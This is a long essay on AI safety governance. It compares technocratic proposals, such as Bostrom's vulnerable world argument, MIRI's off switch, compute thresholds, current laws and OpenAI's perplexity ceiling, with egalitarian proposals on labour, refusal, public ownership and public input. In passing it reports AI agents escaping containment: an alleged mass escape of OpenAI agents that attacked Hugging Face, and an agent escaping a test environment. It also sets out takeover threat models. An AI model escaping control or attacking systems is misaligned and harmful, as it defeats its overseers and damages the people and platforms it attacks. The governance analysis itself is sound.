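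Many technology leaders also seem relaxed about a future governed by machines. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan collect praise from Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and others for Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent "Minds" run a society of great comfort. They argue that such fiction makes it easier to imagine rule by benevolent machines without asking who consented to it. Buterin asked people which fictional future with superintelligent AI they would want to live in, and the Culture was by far the most common answer. He did not share their enthusiasm because he thought the humans in those novels were little more than pets.

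## Technocratic visions: safety through expert bodies and state oversight

In technocratic visions of safe AI, specialists judge how dangerous a system is, and a state or group of states gives them the power to act on that judgement. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) traces this way of governing in the United States to bodies such as the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887, which combined technical expertise with some insulation from politics. Its supporters in AI range from legislators who want companies to publish safety plans to campaigners who want an international body that could halt AI development everywhere. They all believe that governments should act on some dangers before anyone has suffered from them.

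### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of physics. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass, and they could not have kept the secret for long because other physicists would have rediscovered it. He expects that extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many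 cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve the gravest problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

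A black ball could be a weapon that anyone can use, a technology that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, one that gives millions of people a reason to do small things that are disastrous in total, or one with a hidden danger that its inventors set off by accident. An AI system that escapes its makers' control most closely resembles the last kind, and a race between states to build one adds an incentive to move first.

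Bostrom argues that milder remedies protect against only some "black balls", his term for technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. Secrecy fails when others can rediscover the idea, and deterrence fails against people who do not mind dying. Even halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only perhaps 5 or 10 percent, because if a hundred such people could ruin the world with a weapon, fifty probably could too. He concludes that a general solution needs police who can stop almost any individual in time and global institutions that can restrain any state.

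Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He does not recommend building it. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he does not say whether the benefits of such control outweigh its dangers.

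Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball comes into view, because treaties and monitoring systems take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. The Cold War superpowers agreed that nuclear war threatened them both, yet after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is moving towards easy mass destruction and warned about the costs of relying too heavily on governance.

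### Why someone must be able to stop everyone

Technocrats apply similar reasoning to AI. If people lost control of a superintelligent system, they might never regain it, so they would have to prevent the first failure rather than learn from it. But many companies and states may become able to build such a system, and caution by some does not remove the risk from the others. Suppose that ten laboratories each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of a fatal mistake and an eleventh has a 5 percent chance. The combined risk is about 5.9 percent per year, and making the ten careful laboratories perfectly safe would reduce it only to 5 percent. Voluntary restraint could even increase the danger, because a laboratory that slows down falls behind those that don't. Technocrats conclude that someone must have the power to stop any developer, including those that refuse to cooperate.

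The conclusion assumes that nobody could contain a failure once it had begun, which supporters of d/acc dispute because they hope to build defences that could. It also assumes that a single body must hold the power to stop everyone. Several bodies could share that power, although each additional body with a veto slows a decision to stop.

OpenAI's leaders took this position early, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that because the risk might be existential, "we can't just be reactive". They expected the world eventually to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The leading projects might also agree to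 limit how fast capability grows each year, or join a single project run by major governments. They wanted to exempt smaller models from licences and audits, and to let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. Altman repeated the comparison with the IAEA at a summit in India in 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026).

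MIRI goes further in *The Problem*, which makes five claims. The first is that AI will not stop at human ability. The second and third are that a superintelligent system will very probably pursue goals, and that these will very probably be the wrong ones, because developers cannot reliably choose a trained system's goals. The fourth is that a system with the wrong goals would be lethal, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without human interference. The fifth is that governments can still prevent this if they act aggressively enough. The argument depends mostly on the third claim. Someone who expects developers to learn to correct their systems' goals step by step, as they correct other faults, can accept the other four and still see no need for a worldwide halt.

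The "off switch" that MIRI (2024) wants governments to build is a set of institutions. Governments would first identify the parties involved, track the relevant hardware, and confine advanced work to a limited number of secure, monitored sites. They would then agree on plans and a chain of command for a shutdown. MIRI hoped the switch would attract more support than an outright ban because governments could also use it in smaller accidents.

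In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's researchers compared this plan with three alternatives: light regulation much like today's, an American project that seeks control over AI worldwide, and a standoff in which countries sabotage one another's projects. They found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all three. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restates that conclusion and adds that people would probably use the switch once they had it.

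The institute has also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, track chips to check compliance, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer.

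### The regulator's instruments

A licence is the strictest of the usual oversight tools, because the developer may not proceed until an official agrees. An audit allows the developer to proceed but requires it to let outsiders check its work. Regulators use incident reports to learn about failures after they happen, as in aviation, where investigators study small failures to prevent large ones. Published safety frameworks let the developer write its own rules, but journalists and prosecutors can compare its conduct with its promises.

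The choice between incident reports and licences involves what Carvão and colleagues call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its course but do not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Incident reports suit people who expect small failures to come before large ones, while those who fear that the first serious failure will be impossible to recover from have more reason to want licences.

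Audits also depend on how much the auditor can see. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will place evaluators from several independent organisations inside its offices, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would check safety practices, report incidents, and track how much AI research is done by AI. This is far more access than an outsider gets from a finished product, but Anthropic grants it voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

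### What a compute threshold measures

Regulators also have to decide which developers these duties apply to, and most have used compute thresholds. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, as a rule of thumb. For each parameter and token, about two operations go into making a prediction and about four into working out how to adjust the parameter.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Training a dense model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is twelve times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and slightly above the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> in President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the same model used 50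 billion parameters per token, training would take about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, below both thresholds.

Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because a threshold spares thousands of small developers from any paperwork. But it is useful only for dangers that grow with the scale of training. A model that ranks job applicants might have a million parameters and ten million items of training data. Training it would take about 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations, and the EU's threshold is roughly 170 billion times higher. The model could still reject qualified women at every company that buys it. No plausible compute threshold would cover it, so a government that relied on thresholds alone would in effect exclude discrimination by small models from AI safety.

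Thresholds can also miss the dangers they are meant to catch. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would miss some capable models. He also said that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside regulation. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), California alleges in a lawsuit that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped containment in July and attacked the platform for more than two days.

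Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations since June. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research. A lower threshold is only a temporary solution. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take less than 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years.

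The same trend threatens treaties. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. One such proposal, Plan A, assumed that researchers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if a small cluster is enough. MIRI's draft treaty accounts for this possibility by restricting research as well as hardware, but it is much harder for inspectors to find out what researchers are thinking about than to count chips.

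### Current law

The European Union and three American states now have binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, but none of them requires a licence.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** (advanced models) | Developers of general-purpose models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and others that the European Commission designates | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep models secure | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
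| **California SB 53** | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Large developers of advanced models, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
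| **Illinois SB 315** | Large developers of advanced models | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it crosses the compute threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach, which partly addresses McCandlish's concern.

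The AI Act has a second set of rules for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, so they would apply to the biased hiring model whatever its size. These rules were due in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2027. The EU is therefore already enforcing its rules on large-scale danger while job applicants wait for those on discrimination. Industry had complained that technical standards for high-risk systems were late, so the order need not reflect a judgement about which harm is worse.

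California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives them an incentive to promise little. New York's law is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum for a developer of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that weighs only the fine against the cost of delay would have much more reason to comply with the EU law than with New York's.

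Illinois has gone furthest towards independent checking. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers. Several companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026, but the accord is voluntary.

### A ceiling on superintelligence

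On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. None of these laws contains such limits. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also said OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had been costly.

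Their measure comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed industry-wide limits a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He wants laboratories to compare their models' perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate its "loss", researchers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, average this over a long text, and reverse the sign. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values of both mean better prediction.

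OpenAI measures a model's loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki places the next stage at 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks the necessary advances could come as early as 2027. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37 percent to 47 percent, and would reach about 50 percent at the next stage. Small changes in loss can accompany very large changes in ability, so the exact position of a limit would matter and would be hard to explain to a legislature.

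Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but said it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after its first stage of training, when the model has only learned to predict text. Much of the model's ability comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good results on tasks such as writing code.

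Models with similar loss can differ in capability. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the broader capability index that Kaplan uses. Kaplan argues that if laboratories capped only the first stage, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Each laboratory also tests on its own code, so their scores are not comparable, and a laboratory could manipulate its result. Kaplan suggests outside evaluators and independent testers, and thinks scrutiny by regulators might deter manipulation.

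Perplexity may still be a better measure than compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers it to compute alone because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. Such progress lowers perplexity but doesn't show up in a count of operations. But Kaplan's objection applies to any single measure, because once regulators limit it, developers look for gains in whatever it leaves out.

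The proposal also lacks parts that OpenAI had considered essential in 2023. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that crossed it. Their earlier plan included an international inspectorate. The new one is technocracy without state oversight, at least at first, because it relies on companies to agree with one another and assess themselves.

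### Experts and consent

Critics say technocrats let experts decide questions that belong to the public. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that Bostrom and others argue for expert-led governance and push wider democratic debate aside. Some of Bostrom's paper supports that reading. He writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would suffice for one superpower to become strong enough to impose safety on the rest of the world in an emergency.

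But Bostrom's case for preventive policing covers only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as the destruction of a city. Training a large AI model is not such an act, since it is legal and millions of people want to use the results. Anyone who uses his hypothesis to justify a halt to AI therefore needs a further argument, for example that the public would condemn the training if it understood the danger as experts do. That argument is hard to make because experts disagree about the danger.

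Technocrats can answer that democracies often delegate. Elected legislatures let central banks set interest rates and medical agencies approve drugs, and they can take those powers back. A treaty would need governments' consent. A 2025 statement signed by tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". This answer works best for national regulators. Voters in one country cannot dismiss an international authority, and most people do not live in the countries that would lead it. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design the mechanism.

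### Capture through expertise

Technocrats are especially exposed to regulatory capture because they depend on knowledge companies hold. Carvão and colleagues point out that capture need not involve corruption. Regulators may rely on a company's experts to explain its product, move between government and industry, or let companies decide which questions reach the agenda. All of this could happen in AI, where few people outside the leading laboratories have trained an advanced model. OpenAI's proposal is an example of agenda-setting, since the company suggested both the limit and the measure.

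It is less clear that a ceiling would favour the leading companies. If every laboratory had to stop at the same loss, those behind could catch up while the leader waited, so the ceiling would hurt the leader most. It would help all the established laboratories against newcomers only if the safeguards for passing it were very expensive. Anthropic's support for a lower compute threshold is also hard to explain as simple self-interest. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently. A company can still gain from such a position if customers and officials come to trust it more.

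Outside auditors would help, but their independence depends on who pays them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. A public fund that pays AI auditors, or a regulator that assigns them, would avoid that conflict of interest. Neither would solve the shortage of qualified people who have never worked for an AI laboratory and do not hope to work for one.

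### The danger of the controller

Bostrom lists the dangers of his own remedy. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority find every dissenter. If a destructive ideology or interest group captured a world government, no rival state would remain to show that another way of life worked better. Even an unused system creates a risk of what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler could activate it.

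He offers two replies. First, engineers could design the system so that several independent parties must consent before anyone sees the data, and each official sees only what a decision requires. Second, if governments build a careful system in calm times, they might avoid building a worse one in a panic after the first disaster. The second reply depends on a guess about history, and a libertarian can use the same scenario to argue the opposite, because a government in a panic would find it much easier to abuse a system that already existed.

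Controlling AI could be much less intrusive than a panopticon. Advanced chips come from very few factories, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could watch a few hundred buildings and leave everyone else alone. OpenAI's leaders were more pessimistic in 2023, when they wrote that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and that even this might fail.

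Progress in algorithms brings the two views closer together. As long as training a dangerous model requires a huge data centre, inspectors need to watch only huge data centres. As better algorithms reduce the computing power required, inspectors must watch smaller data centres, then ordinary businesses, and perhaps eventually homes. The only way to avoid this is to restrict the research that improves the algorithms, which means policing what scientists study and publish. A modest system of control could therefore become oppressive without any change in its purpose. This is a strong reason to fear the controller, but MIRI can also cite it as a reason to act soon, while the mild version would still work.

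### Shared fears, different remedies

People who fear that AI will cause extinction may still oppose technocratic control because they distrust governments. Suppose two people both put the chance of extinction at 20 percent if nobody controls AI and 5 percent under an international authority. Both consider permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, but one sees a 5 percent chance that the authority would become a permanent tyranny, and the other sees a 25 percent chance. The first supports the authority because it would reduce the total risk of disaster from 20 percent to 10 percent. The second opposes it because it would raise the total risk to 30 percent.

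Actual positions vary in the same way. Buterin fears extinction too but backs d/acc, while MIRI wants a halt. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that in 2025 published a bleak forecast of AI development, thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040 to give the world time to prepare. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman supports independent auditors and shared standards, but in September 2026 he also warned against concentrating AI in a few hands.

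These people's estimates of the probability of disaster vary, and MIRI's is among the highest, so they disagree partly about risk. But even close colleagues differ over what to do. Less than two weeks before he and Brockman published their joint proposal, Altman told the *New York Times* that they agreed it would be a "terrible idea" to hand control to AI. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports, however, that they differed on the risks and safeguards.

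## Egalitarian visions: safety as justice and shared control

Egalitarians consider an AI system safe only if it is safe for the people who have the least say over it. An employer may call its hiring software safe because it never crashes or leaks data. An egalitarian would also want to know which applicants it wrongly rejects, what it records about them, what the workers who labelled its training data earned, and whether applicants can avoid it by looking for work elsewhere. Libertarians would leave most of these matters to the market, and technocrats would give them to an agency. Egalitarians think markets and agencies both tend to serve whoever already has power, so they want the people affected to share control.

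Many who hold this view belong to the AI ethics community, the researchers and advocates who work on fairness, accountability and harm from AI already in use. Its centres include DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, and the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of the technology industry.

### Injustice as a safety failure

Engineers have long defined safety broadly. The American military's system safety standard, for example, defines it as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to property or the environment. Some of the harm that concerns egalitarians fits this definition. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of murder and sexual abuse, and that the work had left some of them mentally scarred. OpenAI used the labels to train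 ChatGPT to filter out such material. This made the product safer for users but harmed the workers' health, so anyone who calls it safe has to explain for whom. DAIR works with founders of the African Content Moderators Union and with Turkopticon, an advocacy group for data workers, because Gebru thinks the labour movement can help curb harmful systems.

Discrimination is harder to classify as a safety problem, since a rejected application is not an injury, but egalitarians argue that a wrong decision can ruin someone as thoroughly as an accident. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a self-learning model that took nationality into account. It ordered many of them to repay money they did not have, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

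Averages can hide this sort of damage. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. A company that tested its program mostly on lighter-skinned men would have found few errors.

Surveillance can do harm even when a system makes no mistakes. More accurate face recognition, for example, is worse for a dissident in hiding. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), AI Now's main report of that year, gives the commercial example of surveillance pricing, in which companies collect data on each customer to work out how much that person will pay for groceries or a taxi. Egalitarians worry at least as much about systems that obey an employer or a police force as about systems that disobey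 the people who run them, which is the concern of researchers on AI control.

Corporate concentration makes all of this harder to escape, because people cannot take their business elsewhere if every alternative depends on the same few companies. It also creates a technical weakness, because a single failure can stop banks, hospitals and schools all at once if they rent computing from the same provider.

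Brennan and colleagues think people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. In 2025 they also made a much weaker argument, that AI often fails at basic tasks, that nobody had found a profitable use for it and that investment in it was a bubble. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics, so AI's incompetence is no longer a good reason to resist it. But Brennan and colleagues point out that their argument about power holds whether or not the technology works. It becomes stronger as models improve, because a machine that can do a profession's work gives its owner more leverage over the people in that profession.

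Their programme relies on workers more than on regulators. They call union organising the clearest path to protection, since workers can influence how their employers use AI. They also want a "zero trust" policy that bans the most harmful uses outright and gives companies no role in evaluating themselves. By that standard, the audits that Anthropic volunteers to host would not be enough. AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact*, a 2026 essay on the international AI summits, warns that voluntary commitments can create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before.

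### The People's AI Action Plan

On 22 July 2025, the day before the Trump administration was due to publish its AI Action Plan, a coalition of more than ninety organisations launched a People's AI Action Plan in response. According to the AI Now Institute, the coalition included unions of teachers, service workers and screenwriters, as well as environmental groups, civil rights lawyers and a church ministry. Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* (2025) gives a later total of more than 130 organisations. The coalition objected that the technology industry was writing the government's plan. It wanted teachers, workers, health-care providers and the communities most affected by AI to drive decisions about its use, including decisions never to use some kinds of AI.

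The document is closer to a statement of aims than its name suggests. The coalition calls for public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security for all, and leaves the policies to its members. This probably helped to hold the coalition together, because its supporters want different things. Cathy Kennedy, the president of National Nurses United, said at the launch that nurses support AI that improves care and oppose AI that cuts labour costs at patients' expense, whereas one member organisation is called Stop Gen AI.

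Egalitarians who agree that the largest companies should not decide how AI is developed can still disagree about the alternative. Some want people to refuse the technology, some want the public to own it, and some want the people it affects to help design it.

### Refusal

Refusing a technology means deciding that nobody should build it or that a particular institution should not use it. MIRI wants governments to halt one line of research by treaty, while egalitarian refusal usually concerns a particular use and begins with people close to it. In 2018, for example, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Legislators can refuse too, and the EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes. In April 2026 the AI Now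 Institute published a toolkit of policies that American states and towns can use to stop new data centres.

When Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon gave the work to other companies. Refusal stops a project only if the people who refuse control something it cannot do without, such as a building permit or a rare skill. A town can keep a data centre off its land, but the developer may build in the next town. Local campaigns therefore often lead to demands for national law. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligence throughout the United States.

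Refusal can also take away services that people want. Many blind people use AI to describe photographs and read labels. A ban on every model whose makers exploited data workers might remove those services, and a sighted campaigner is poorly placed to judge whether the loss is worthwhile.

### Public and common ownership

Egalitarians who think AI could be useful in better hands want to change who owns it. Under public ownership, a government pays for the computers or the model and answers to voters for them. Under common ownership, the users manage a resource together under rules they set, as some villages do with pastures and irrigation channels. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that such arrangements can last for centuries if users can monitor one another and change the rules. O'Neill and colleagues propose treating AI as a commons, and would favour tools that increase people's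 autonomy over agents that act on their own.

Public AI already exists on a modest scale. In 2025 Switzerland's two federal technical universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They used a public supercomputer to train it on 15 trillion tokens of text. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a little under two-thirds of the EU's threshold for advanced models. A small country can evidently build a respectable model, but to match the leading companies, governments would have to spend far more and build the kind of data centres that other egalitarians are trying to stop.

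DAIR would avoid the race to build larger models. Gebru wrote in 2023 that many organisations around the world should build small models for particular tasks, and that the main profits from language technology should go to the language's speakers. Her example was Lesan, a translation start-up run by DAIR's Asmelash Teka. She wrote that organisations like it outperformed the large companies' general systems. General models have improved greatly since then, so the comparison would need to be repeated.

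India's experience suggests that public infrastructure alone does not keep control public. In *Reframing Impact*, AI Now describes the country's state-backed systems for digital identity, payments and data exchange. Promoters presented these systems as an alternative to the large technology companies, but Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate payments. Automated decisions have also locked people out of welfare, with little accountability. AI Now fears that "democratization" of AI will similarly mean giving everyone a chatbot while the same companies keep the computers and the foundation models. In *Beyond Impact Lingo*, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) complain that people use terms such as "AI for Good" and "sovereignty" to justify a future of exclusion and environmental exploitation.

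AI Now concludes that communities always lose in contests between states and technology companies, whereas a libertarian could cite the welfare failures as proof that nobody should trust a state with such systems. Ownership determines who can sell a system and who profits from it, but people who want a say in how it treats them also need a part in decisions about it.

### Asking the public to write the rules

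Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a list for a chatbot that could replace the company's own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the results.

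The organisers recruited a sample that resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people can agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements. Polis sorted the voters by opinion into two groups, and the organisers kept statements that both groups supported. They then merged these and reworded them as instructions for a model.

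About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Models trained on each list performed about equally well in language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias across nine social categories. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution of its commercial model, Claude, but did not adopt the public's list as a whole.

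The search for consensus removed some of the most political statements. Participants disagreed, for example, about whether a chatbot should put the common good before individual liberty, so neither answer reached the final list. The average participant voted on only a few dozen statements and did not discuss them with anyone. People outside the United States also use Claude but had no vote.

Above all, Anthropic chose the question, so participants could say how a chatbot should answer but not whether the company should build it or who should profit. In 1969 the policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation on a ladder, with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. This exercise belongs around the middle, with consultation, because Anthropic kept the power to ignore the result.

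Google convened specialists instead of a random sample. Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)*, evaluate a group that included people from universities and from organisations such as PolicyLink, which works on racial and economic equity. Unlike voters on a website, such a group can develop a criticism over several meetings, but the public did not choose its members. Nine of the seventeen people who wrote the evaluation worked for Google.

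High attendance does not guarantee influence either. India's 2026 AI summit recorded 600,000 participants, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), but critics complained of corporate capture and the physical exclusion of civil society.

### AI agents as representatives

Few people have time to study AI policy, and companies rarely share private information with outsiders. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could help. An agent interviews a person, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while another AI system drafts the policy.

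The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, analysed responses from 746 Americans who took part in three processes, each time dividing a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. For privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. In one process, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent spoke for the participant. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone. Participants rated their satisfaction out of ten, giving direct discussion 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9 and the single system 6.1.

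Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, based on a questionnaire after each process. On the ten-point scale, agents closed only about half of the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points). In direct discussion, participants were also talking to machines. When the researchers asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly.

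An agent's influence depended partly on its instructions. In nearly 6,000 discussions on behalf of simulated people, the researchers measured influence by how close the final budget came to each person's own. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those running on four rival models. People who can pay for a better model, or know how to instruct one, could therefore have more influence than their neighbours. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

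Agents may also agree too easily. In an earlier experiment, they drafted policies in words and ended every discussion at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to budgets to force a conflict. But participants then had to allocate the whole budget among priorities the researchers had chosen, so they could not refuse. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify public input, not to replace it.

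### The TESCREAL argument

Some egalitarians see little point in helping to draft a chatbot's rules because they reject the leading laboratories' main goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task a person can. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the ideas motivating the pursuit of AGI descend from Anglo-American eugenics. Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to some of the movements the paper criticises.

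The acronym TESCREAL stands for seven movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds, and extropians were an early, especially optimistic branch. Singularitarians expect self-improving machines to transform the world, while modern cosmists hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space. Rationalists study how to reason better, effective altruists study how to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

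The genealogy begins with eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. The biologist Julian Huxley, later president of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Modern transhumanists replaced control of breeding with individual enhancement. In the 1990s an extropian mailing list brought together people who later shaped the debate on AI, including Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. Wealthy sympathisers then helped fund AI laboratories and research on AI's dangers. Gebru and Torres conclude that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

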